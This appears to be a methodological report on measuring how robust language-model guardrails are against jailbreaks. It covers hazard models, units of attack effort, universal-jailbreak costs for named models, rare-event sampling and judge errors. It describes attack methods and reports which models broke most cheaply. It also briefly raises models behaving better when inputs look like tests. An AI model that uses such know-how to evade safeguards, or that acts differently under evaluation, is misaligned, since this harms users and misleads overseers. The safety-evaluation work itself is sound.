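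Regression can show which factors change the hazard. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) give each run one row of data per step until it fails, then fit an ordinary logistic regression with a separate intercept for each step. In their 84,540 runs, failure means that an agent gives up waiting for a larger reward, but the method would work equally well if failure meant a harmful answer. If the complementary log-log link replaces the logit, each coefficient is the logarithm of a hazard ratio, the factor by which a condition multiplies the hazard.

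Talokar and colleagues used a related method, the Cox model, to estimate hazard ratios for six languages relative to English. For Gemini 3 Flash, the 95% confidence interval for Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08, so attacks succeeded sooner in Urdu than in English. For Qwen3-Next, the interval for Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74. A low hazard like this can result from incompetence as well as refusal. The researchers attribute it mainly to the agent using its tools poorly in Telugu and leaving the harmful task unfinished.

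The Cox model assumes that a factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) found that this assumption failed for important factors in 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models. The event it measured was a wrong answer under pressure, not a harmful one. An abrupt change of subject raised the hazard, but a larger total amount of change over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt. Selection could produce the same result, because the conversations that survive many changes of subject are mostly those in which the model was less likely to fail from the start.

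### Are turns and length the active ingredient?

Several studies report that guardrails weaken as conversations get longer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that the rate of safe responses was high at the first turn and fell as low as 15% later, though it tested only three open models on two harmful objectives. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single-turn ones grew as the number of turns rose from two to six. That benchmark groups conversations by how many turns a successful attack had needed, so the groups also differ in their requests and in how the attacks were built.

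*M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn attacks into single prompts. The condensed versions worked about as well as the originals, and better against many models. The content of an attack may therefore matter more than the number of turns.

Studies of context length raise a similar doubt. *LongSafety* (2025) took 200 cases with more than 8,000 words of context and shortened them by keeping the paragraphs most relevant to the safety problem. The safety of Llama 3.1 models declined steadily as the context grew. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it dropped sharply between no context and about 500 words, then hardly changed. Because the most relevant paragraphs were included first, the text added at longer lengths was less and less relevant, which may explain the plateau.

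*LongGuard* (2026) separated the effect of length from that of dilution for guardrail classifiers, the filters that flag unsafe text. When harmless text surrounded an unsafe passage, the classifiers caught 76% of unsafe cases at 250 tokens but only 25% at 32,000. When repetitions of the unsafe passage filled the space instead, the share caught fell only from about 85% to 68%. Most of the decline therefore came from dilution, so the share of the text that is harmless is a better measure of dose than length.

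### Where the analogy fails

Attack strength has no natural unit, unlike a drug dose, which can be measured in milligrams. Testers can use turns, tokens or benchmark scores instead, but the slope b depends on which they choose. If one tester records strength as x and another as x², the second finds half the slope for the same guardrail. Comparing guardrails on a common scale is safer. If guardrail A has a higher ED50 than guardrail B on the same series of attacks, it still does after any relabelling of strength that keeps the attacks in order.

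The curve also does not have to rise with attack strength. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that attacks which disguise a request in codes or less common languages produced less harmful answers than their low refusal rates would suggest, probably because the disguise makes the model's responses worse. For example, if a stronger disguise raises the chance that the model doesn't refuse from 10% to 90% but lowers the chance that its answer is usable from 90% to 5%, the chance of a usable harmful answer falls from 9% to 4.5%. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that adding text to the context changed AI agents' refusal rates unpredictably and raised them sharply for some models. A logistic curve fitted to such data would have a slope near zero, which would hide both the rise and the fall.

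The same dose can have very different effects in different settings. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attack text fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play. An ordinary personality description raised one attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. With a slope of 1, multiplying the dose by 68 would have the same effect. In another pairing of model and attack, the rate fell from 54% to 2%.

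Park and colleagues also report that at least one of five personality descriptions raised the success rate in 18 of 21 pairings. That count is weak evidence of an effect, because if the five descriptions and the default setting were interchangeable, one of the five would still have the highest success rate in about 17 or 18 of the 21 pairings. Chance is much less likely to explain the size of the largest shifts.

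Finally, attackers try something weak first and escalate only if the model refuses, so the strongest attacks go to the hardest requests. Suppose that half of the requests have P = 50% at dose 1 and half have P = 1%, all with b = 1. An attacker who used dose 10 on every request would succeed half of the time. An attacker who used dose 10 only after dose 1 had failed would succeed on 37% of those second attempts, so anyone who plots these results against dose will underestimate its effect.

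A tester can avoid this bias by trying every request at every strength, whatever the model answered before. That gives a proper curve for a fixed series of attacks but leaves out the attacker's skill in deciding what to try next. To measure that skill, the tester has to let the attacker adapt freely and record how much effort each success took.

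## In what unit should attack effort be counted, and what does a break cost?

An adaptive attacker can use several resources at once: calls to the target model, calls to another model that writes the prompts, computation, money and working time. Some attacks make few calls to the target but use a lot of private computation, while others consist only of a long series of calls. The choice of unit can therefore determine which attack appears to take less effort and which guardrail appears stronger.

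| Unit | What it captures | What it hides | Who can observe it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to the target | Exposure to filters, rate limits and bans | The length of each call, and all work done elsewhere | The attacker and the target's provider |
| Calls to an attacking model | Automated writing and revising of prompts | The size of that model, and prompts written by people | The attacker, and the provider of the attacking model if it is a hosted one |
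| Computation | The work of all the models on one scale | The risk of detection, and human skill | Only someone who knows the size of every model involved |
| Money | What the attacker pays for model use | Pricing decisions, and skill or tools the attacker already has | The attacker; testers can estimate it from list prices |
| Expert hours | Human search and ingenuity | How skilled, informed and well equipped the expert is | The people doing the work |

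### Calls to the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures attack effort mainly in calls to the target model. Every attack on a deployed model has to make these calls, testers can count them exactly, and providers limit them. Each of the 11 attack methods tested could make up to 100 calls per request. Three methods used fixed sets of hand-written templates, one made random changes to the request, and seven used a language model to write or revise prompts. Refusals, blocked requests and practice runs all counted as calls, and an attack on a request stopped at its first success. The test used 200 HarmBench requests and five target models, including GPT-4o.

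The result for each method is a curve that gives the attack success rate for every number of calls up to the cap. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the curves of two methods cross:

| Method | Success within 5 calls | Success within 100 calls | Average calls used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search guided by an attacking model | 60.5% | 91.5% | 16.2 |
| Random changes | 43.5% | 96.0% | 27.4 |

The guided search reached 60.5% within 5 calls and 91.5% within 100, while random changes reached 43.5% and 96.0%. If one paper had tested one method with 5 calls and another paper had tested the other with 100, the method with 100 calls would have looked better, whichever method that was. At 100 calls, the order also depends on the target. Against GPT-4o, the guided search reached 85.0% and random changes only 54.5%.

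Dividing the average number of calls by the success rate gives the number of calls per success. *TRACE* uses this measure for any unit of effort. The random changes obtained more answers than the guided search, but they took about 29 calls per success, compared with about 18 for the guided search.

This measure depends heavily on the cap, because an attack uses every allowed call on a request where it never succeeds. Suppose an attack succeeds on the first call for half of the requests and never succeeds on the rest. Against the same guardrail, it averages 101 calls per success with a cap of 100 calls per request, 1,001 with a cap of 1,000, and 2 with a cap of one.

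Menon and Cheng (2026) emphasise in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that calls also matter because each one gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. They score a success that took K extra calls as 1 − 0.2(K/N)², where N is the maximum allowed. The 0.2 is arbitrary, not a measured detection rate. If each failed call carried a 1% risk of a ban, an attacker would avoid a ban through 250 failures only 8% of the time, but a success at the end of a 250-call limit would still score about 0.8.

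Their results for one method also show how such a score can lose its meaning. On all three models they tested, the score was exactly 20% below the ordinary success rate, for example 48% instead of 60%. That is the largest discount the formula allows, so every success counted as if it had used the full budget, and the score doesn't show when the successes came.

### What target calls leave out

In He and colleagues' test, the method that needed the fewest target calls succeeded on 98.7% of requests, averaged over the five targets, and used 3.9 target calls per request. However, it may call the attacking model several times before each target call, so He and colleagues count attacker calls separately. Among the methods that used an attacking model against Llama 3.1 8B, none needed both the fewest target calls and the fewest attacker calls.

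There is no fixed rate for converting calls to the attacker's model into calls to the target. An attacker who runs a small model on a private computer can call it thousands of times without risking a ban, but may be able to make only a few dozen calls to the target.

Neither count includes human work. One set of eight hand-written templates succeeded on 90.7% of requests on average, with at most eight target calls and no attacker calls. He and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol leaves out the labour of devising such templates, as well as the number of tokens and the price of each call. The protocol also covers only single-turn attacks.

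### The case for computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose measuring all attacks on guardrails by the computation they use. Security engineers rate systems in a similar way, by their work factor, the amount of computation needed to break them. A language model with N parameters needs about 2NL arithmetic operations to process L tokens. Attacks that use the model's internals also compute gradients, which show how a small change to the prompt would affect the output, and this takes about 4NL more operations. A tester can add up the operations used by the target, the attacking model and the judge, then convert the total into electricity, hours of chip time or dollars.

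They plot the success rate against the average computation spent per request and find the amount at which the success rate reaches one half. This amount is an ED50 with computation as the dose. Attacks with the same final success rate can differ on this measure. Against one model without safety training, three kinds of attack all reached 100% within ten steps, but the gradient-based one needed 6.4 times as much computation as fixed templates to reach 50%.

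Computation also rises with the size of the target model, even if the guardrail is no stronger. The gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Much of this increase is probably due to the larger model having about 15 times as many parameters, so each token takes about 15 times as many operations. With the templates, the increase was only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no models larger than about 8 billion parameters and allowed at most ten steps per request.

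He and colleagues object that outsiders can't work out how much computation a closed model uses, because they don't know its size. They also point out that the same total computation can involve very different amounts of contact with the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues, for example, optimised prompts against a small open model and then used them on Qwen3-8B, where 15% of requests yielded a harmful answer. If Qwen3-8B had been a hosted model, its provider would have seen only the finished prompts, not the computation used to optimise them.

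Computation is a reasonable main unit for open models, because an attacker can run them privately and nobody can ban the attacker. For a deployed system, target calls are the better choice, with attacker calls or computation reported alongside them.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

The most striking dollar figures come from the *AI Security Leaderboard* of the nonprofit FAR.AI. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million different attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500.

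The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each combination was first tested on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, it was tested on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, on the domain's full set of 72. Timm and colleagues call a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

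| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Average combinations tried per success | Published cost per success | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 16 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 56 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | probably over 330 | over $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | probably over 330 | over $14,200 | 0 |

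The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attempts, but it counts combinations instead. If 6.3% of random combinations work, an attacker has to try about 16 on average. The $58 is the total spent on testing Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 combinations that worked. Each combination cost about $3.65 to test, compared with about $5.00 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the difference between $58 and $278 comes from Gemini's lower success rate, and the rest from its higher testing cost. If a provider doubled its prices, the cost of a jailbreak would double even if the guardrail stayed the same.

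FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough for an attack that works on Grok across every domain tested. A combination needed to work in only one domain to count, and none was universal in biology. The announcement also gives a cost of $24 for the cyber domain alone.

Someone who wants a single jailbreak would pay a slightly different amount from the average over 63 successes, because they also have to check that the jailbreak works reliably. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate the cost for an attacker who tests each combination on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, tests the survivors on 103 requests in total, and stops at the first one that passes. The eight-request screen saves a lot of money because a combination that works on 10% of requests passes it only 0.5% of the time,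 while one that works on 80% passes 99% of the time.

Leaving out biology, a universal jailbreak costs this attacker $102–$206 with Grok and $307–$581 with Gemini, depending on the domain. The cyber figure for Grok is $206, almost nine times the $24 in the announcement. Without the screen, the ranges rise to $719–$954 for Grok and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini. Grok remained the cheapest to break under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the amounts.

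Two parts of the calculation are questionable. First, it raises the estimated cost when the successful combinations resemble each other, but an attacker who picks combinations at random will need the same number of tries on average whether the 63 successes share one idea or use 63 different ones. The similarity matters more to the provider, who may be able to block them all with one fix. Second, the estimated cost falls when the 75% bar is raised, partly because the attacker then needs fewer requests to confirm a success. But a jailbreak that meets a strict bar also meets a looser one, so the estimated cost should never be higher for the looser bar.

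Judge errors also affect the cost. In a check against human labels, the automated judges missed 24% of the harmful answers overall and 33% of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67% and fail to reach the bar. This may partly explain why Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no universal jailbreaks in biology. The bar was still reachable, since the older Grok 4.3 had ten among the expert combinations.

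### What "over $14,200" means

With no successes in 1,000 random combinations, the share that work is probably below about 0.3%, by the rule of three. The figure of 330 tries comes from this bound, which is about one in 330. There could still be many jailbreaks, since 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000.

The headline figures of $58 and more than $14,000 are different kinds of estimate. The $58 is a plain average, while the $14,200 comes from the appendix's calculation for an attacker who checks each jailbreak. At $3.65 to $5.00 per combination, 330 tries would cost only about $1,200 to $1,700, although the cost per combination may differ for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A comparison within the appendix is fairer and still shows a large gap, with the lower bound about 70 to 140 times the cost for Grok.

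The $14,200 figure is also the same for every model and domain without a success, and for attackers with and without the screen. Under the appendix's formula, it should vary with the price of a call and the number of tests per combination, so it looks like a common ceiling rather than a separate estimate for each model.

The dollar figures also leave out skill. The red teamer's combinations worked 77% of the time against Grok and 46% against Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for random ones. Someone with that experience would need one or two tries where a random search needs 16 or 56, but the published costs don't include the red teamer's pay or years of practice. FAR.AI warns that the figures apply to an attacker who already has its toolkit.

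Timm and colleagues left out attacks that learn from the target's responses, which cost more but can work better against strong guardrails. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply only to fixed attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

For newer models, the testing company Gray Swan publishes success rates instead of costs. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one attempt at chemical misuse succeeds at 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar costs, because the attacks differ and a single success is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

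### Forty times as many expert hours

Measuring effort in expert time accounts for the attacker's skill, which the dollar figures leave out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes with the earlier model and more than 7 hours with the later one, about 40 times as long.

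The 10 minutes was the time it took to find and apply an attack that someone had already published, whereas the later model required a new one. The comparison therefore partly measures which attacks were public at the time. If the institute had published its new attack and the provider had not fixed the weakness, the next expert might have broken the later model in minutes as well. According to the institute, a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop such an attack.

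One search per model is also very little data. As a rough model, suppose an expert at work is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any given minute. Given a single search of 7 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average search time would then run from about 2 hours to more than 270, and the interval for the ratio between the two models from about 1.1 to 1,600. Real search times probably vary less than this, and the need for a new attack is separate evidence that the later guardrail was stronger. But the factor of 40 only roughly indicates how much stronger it was.

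The result also depends on the team. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, called time to break "a pretty rough metric" in the December talk *State of Jailbreaks* and said the team's methods had improved along with the defences. A better team needs less time, so the 40-fold rise may understate how much the guardrails improved.

The choice of harmful request can affect the time needed to break a model as much as the six months between the two models. Davies reported that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. For the latest models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

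Later figures do not simply continue the trend. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the same team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That time is close to the earlier seven hours, but the test concerned a different kind of harm, so it does not show that progress has stopped.

Hours can also stop being the relevant unit when attacks are automated. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that defeats Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters around the model. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking these filters and had fully succeeded only once. Once a program can search for attacks, the main constraints on the next break are the number of calls, computation and the risk of a ban.

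In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed grading jailbreaks on several scales instead of looking for a single unit. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scales include how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The proposal is modeled on CVSS, the standard rating system for software vulnerabilities, which combines several grades into one score. A combined score needs weights, and choosing them would again require deciding how many calls or dollars an hour of expert work is worth.

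## How can a harmful-answer rate too low to observe be estimated?

At a million requests a day, a compliance probability p of one in a million produces one harmful answer a day on average, but a tester who draws 1,000 samples before release has a 99.9% chance of seeing none. If one does appear, the tester would estimate p at 0.1%, which is a thousand times too high.

The number of harmful answers in n samples has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error of the estimated p, which for small p is about

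1/√(np).

The relative error depends only on the expected number of harmful answers, np, and an error of 10% takes about 100 of them. That means 10,000 samples if p is 1% and 100 million if p is one in a million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 100 billion samples for a probability of one in a billion.

### Sampling from a more compliant model

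Angell and colleagues avoid most of this work with importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They sample from an altered version of the model that complies more often. To correct for the alteration, they weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer.

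Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities that the original and altered models give response x, and let J(x) be the judge's label, 1 or 0, as before. With n responses from the altered model, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ J(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

This is right on average. The altered model gives response x with probability Q(x), so the expected value of each term is

Σ Q(x) × J(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) × J(x) = p,

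where the sums run over all possible responses. Q cancels out, so the estimate has no systematic error however much the altered model differs from the original. The one condition is that Q(x) must be above zero for every harmful response that the original model could give. Any response that the altered model can never produce drops out of the sum, which makes the estimate too low.

Suppose that the original model can give only two harmful answers to a request, A and B, with a total probability of 10 in a million. The table shows two possible altered models:

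| Response | Original model | First altered model | Weight | Second altered model | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answer A | 2 in a million | 10% | 0.00002 | 50% | 0.000004 |
| Harmful answer B | 8 in a million | 40% | 0.00002 | 0.01% | 0.08 |
| Refusal | 99.999% | 50% | not counted | 49.99% | not counted |

With the first altered model, about 50 of 100 samples are harmful and each has a weight of 0.00002. The estimate is 50 × 0.00002/100, or 10 in a million, with a relative error of 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million samples to be as accurate.

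The second altered model complies just as often, but it almost never gives answer B, the original model's more likely harmful answer. In 99% of 100-sample tests, B never appears, and the estimate is about 2 in a million, a fifth of the true value. In the other 1%, a single B raises the estimate to about 80 times the true value. These errors cancel out on average, but a tester usually runs only one test.

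The low estimate also looks more reliable than it is. Its true relative error is 800%, but the usual formula gives about 10% because all the harmful answers in the sample have the same weight. Yang and colleagues point out that consistent weights in a sample cannot show that the altered model covers all the ways the original might give a harmful answer.

They divide the error into two parts:

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

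Here r is the share of the altered model's responses that are harmful. D measures how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of different harmful answers. It is the variance of their weights, each divided by the average weight, so it is zero for the first altered model and about 3,200 for the second. If the model is not altered, r equals p and D is zero, which gives the error of ordinary sampling.

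Long responses make D harder to control, because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model gives every token of an answer a probability 5% higher than the altered model does, the weight is about 1.6 after ten tokens and about 17,000 after 200. A good altered model therefore has to comply much more often than the original while still wording its harmful answers similarly.

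### How accurate are the estimates in practice?

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. In tests on two other behaviours, flattery and made-up facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

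The evidence is weak when p is low, though. When p is 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference value has a relative error of 100%. The comparison also excludes requests with no harmful answer in those 10,000 samples. A request with p = 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being excluded, and if it is included, its reference value is on average about 60% too high. Even with ten harmful answers in 10,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%.

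Some published estimates are far too low for ordinary sampling to confirm. For one request about making someone feel inferior, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The zero means only that the altered model's sample contained no harmful answers with a measurable weight. The figure of 1 in 8 million for Llama-3.1-8B, given earlier, is also best read as "very low".

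An independent rerun had mixed results. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate and averaged five estimates. They compared it with a method of their own, which uses only the original model:

| Category of request | 10,000 ordinary samples | Altered model | Weighted ensemble |
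| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The altered model's estimates were off by 31 to 129%. However, only 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of its responses were harmful, about as few as the original's, so the method had little chance to help. The rerun shows that a tester can easily end up with a poor altered model, but it is weaker evidence of how well a good one works. These probabilities are also high enough to estimate by ordinary sampling. Five sets of 1,024 ordinary samples would have had relative errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, about as good as the weighted ensemble's or better.

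Weighted ensemble sampling generates many responses in parallel and pauses at set points to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to become harmful. It then copies responses in the small groups and discards some in the large ones. Copies split the weight of the original response equally, so if a response with a weight of 1 in 1,000 becomes ten copies, each has a weight of 1 in 10,000. The estimated rate of harmful answers is the total weight of the harmful responses, and it is correct on average however the responses are grouped.

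The gain over ordinary sampling was small in the one test where Liu and colleagues report it in detail. The task was to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces a toxic story, which it does about once in 80,000 stories. The best version of their method needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. Its average estimate was within a few percent of the reference value, but that value is uncertain by about 28% because it rests on about 13 toxic stories in a million samples.

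The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. For another story, Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a response counted as toxic, which raised the true probability of a toxic response from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused the old samples, estimates from the altered model were 58% too low, because it had rarely produced the milder responses that now counted. Estimates from most versions of the weighted ensemble were within about 2% of the true probability.

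The most convincing tests of estimates of very low probabilities involve single words, not harmful answers. Yang and colleagues estimated the chance that a given word appears in a short text by GPT-2 or Gemma-2, two small models. They could check their results because the model assigns the word a probability at every step, even in texts where it never appears. Estimates of harmfulness can't be checked this way, because a judge has to assess harmfulness from the response itself.

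For words with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, their version of importance sampling needed about 1,100 samples of 50 tokens to come within a factor of ten of the true value in 95% of runs. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Including the computation needed to create the altered model reduced the advantage to a factor of about 950.

Importance sampling had a much smaller advantage for events that required three words. Ordinary sampling took less compute overall when these events had probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 or higher, and for the rarest of them it took 11 to 35 times as much compute as importance sampling. Harmful answers can take far more forms than short texts containing three required words, so the gains for single words are probably a poor guide to what testers can expect.

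Importance sampling also requires access that, for most commercial models, only the developer has. The tester needs the probability that the original model assigns to every token of each sampled answer, and Angell and colleagues' method also needs the model's parameters. The test can in principle account for output filters, because the tester can run them on the sampled answers and count blocked answers as harmless.

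### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Importance sampling estimates p for one prompt at a time, but a deployed system receives millions of different prompts, and a few of them can account for most of the harmful answers. Suppose ten of a million daily requests have p = 50% and the rest have p = 1 in a million. The ten produce five harmful answers a day on average, and the others together produce about one. A test set of 1,000 requests would probably contain none of the ten.

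Jones and colleagues try to forecast such high-risk queries from a small test set. They measure p for each test query and then look at how the highest values grow with the number of queries. They convert each p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, they assume that

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

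where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The highest score to expect among n queries is roughly the one that a share 1/n of queries exceed, so they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for ψ.

The line has a simple meaning in terms of p. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor, which is below 1. The table gives an example where that factor is two thirds:

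| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p of the worst query | p of the worst query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

A tester who sampled each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. Yet one of the next 100,000 queries may have a p of nearly 2%, according to the forecast.

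The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the largest of a large number of independent draws approximately follows one of three types of curve. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that becomes a straight line on this scale. The theory does not guarantee that language models belong to the Gumbel type, or that a test set of 1,000 queries reaches far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues support both assumptions mainly by checking the forecasts.

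For their main tests, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results for up to 90,000 others, or up to 500,000 drawn with repetition for one measure. The targets were two Claude models and their base versions. To save computation, p was usually the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a key word in it. They compared their forecasts with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the scores. The table converts the average errors into the factor by which a forecast typically missed:

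| What they forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest p among the new queries | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 6 | about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one sample per query | 19 | 333 |

The tail fit is clearly better, but a typical error of a factor of 47 is large. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten. For both figures to hold, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The forecast is therefore usually informative but occasionally useless, and the tester can't tell from the method which case applies. The tail fit's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

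A smaller experiment came closer to measuring compliance. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each query and counted those that contained the key word. Their forecasts of the highest p among up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when they assumed that the highest p in the test set would remain the highest. But 500 samples can't measure probabilities much below 1 in 500, so the behaviour in this experiment was much less rare than in the main tests.

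Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates for a similar forecast. If a share F of queries have p at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries has p above it is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from a random 30% of the rewordings mentioned earlier, and the formula predicted the results for the other 70% well.

This test was easier than it sounds because, with 25 rewordings per request and a random split, nearly every request had rewordings in both parts. The "unseen" queries were therefore new wordings of familiar requests. The forecast also used F directly from the data, without a fitted tail, so it assigned zero probability to any p higher than the highest in the test set.

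### When deployed queries differ from test queries

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, and say they did not study what happens when the two differ. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the forecast on a more natural collection of real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, although chance errors in fitting the line usually make it too high. In one example, which they picked for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was about 60 times too low.

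The forecast can be too low because the test set lacks a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt type that makes up one in a hundred million prompts and usually gets a harmful answer. A test set of a million prompts has a 1% chance of containing one, while a deployment with ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred. If the test set contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts, and no statistical method can recover the missing kind from them. The forecast can also be too low because the tail curves away from a straight line.

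Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest risks follow the line, instead of changing the forecast. In an artificial task where the model had to protect a password, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst risks. It is less clear whether it would work for a kind of harmful request that neither the training nor the test includes.

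Users also word their requests differently from a benchmark, and even harmless rewordings can shift p by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues drew 100 samples for each of 100 requests. Switching from the original wording to the rewording with the highest estimated p raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A precise estimate for a benchmark's wording is therefore a poor predictor of p for a particular user's wording. A forecast across queries can account for this only if the test set includes the kinds of wording that people use.

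Developers can take test queries from past traffic or from a small trial release, as Jones and colleagues suggest, and update the forecast as new queries arrive. But attackers adapt their queries to the model, so past traffic represents them less well than it represents ordinary users. Realistic prompts also do not solve the original sampling problem. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how common behaviours are under realistic prompts but loses resolution when they are rare enough.

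A model might also give harmful answers less often when its input looks like a test. If p is one in a hundred million on inputs that look like tests and one in a million otherwise, even a perfect estimate from the test is 100 times too low. This difference can come only from the input, so a tester can remove it by copying a real request exactly, along with the system prompt and the earlier conversation. The same model with the same settings then has the same p as it had in use. Copying the input is fairly easy for a chatbot but much harder for an AI agent, whose input includes the websites, files and programs it works with.

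## How much of a success rate is produced by the judge?

Every estimate of a compliance probability p counts the responses that a judge labelled harmful, so it includes the judge's mistakes. A false positive is a harmless response that the judge flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful response that it misses. A small false-positive rate adds little to the measured success rate when each request gets one attempt, but it adds more when one success in N attempts is enough, because each attempt is another chance for a false positive.

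### False positives add up

Suppose that a model never complies, and that the judge wrongly flags a share f of its responses. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that the judge flags at least one of N responses to a request is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. This is the formula for repeated attempts with f in place of p:

| False-positive rate f | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
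| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |

If a judge mistakes 0.1% of refusals for compliance, a model that refuses everything appears to comply with 63% of requests within 1,000 attempts at each. The figure is lower if the same average error rate is concentrated on a few requests, as is also true of compliance probabilities.

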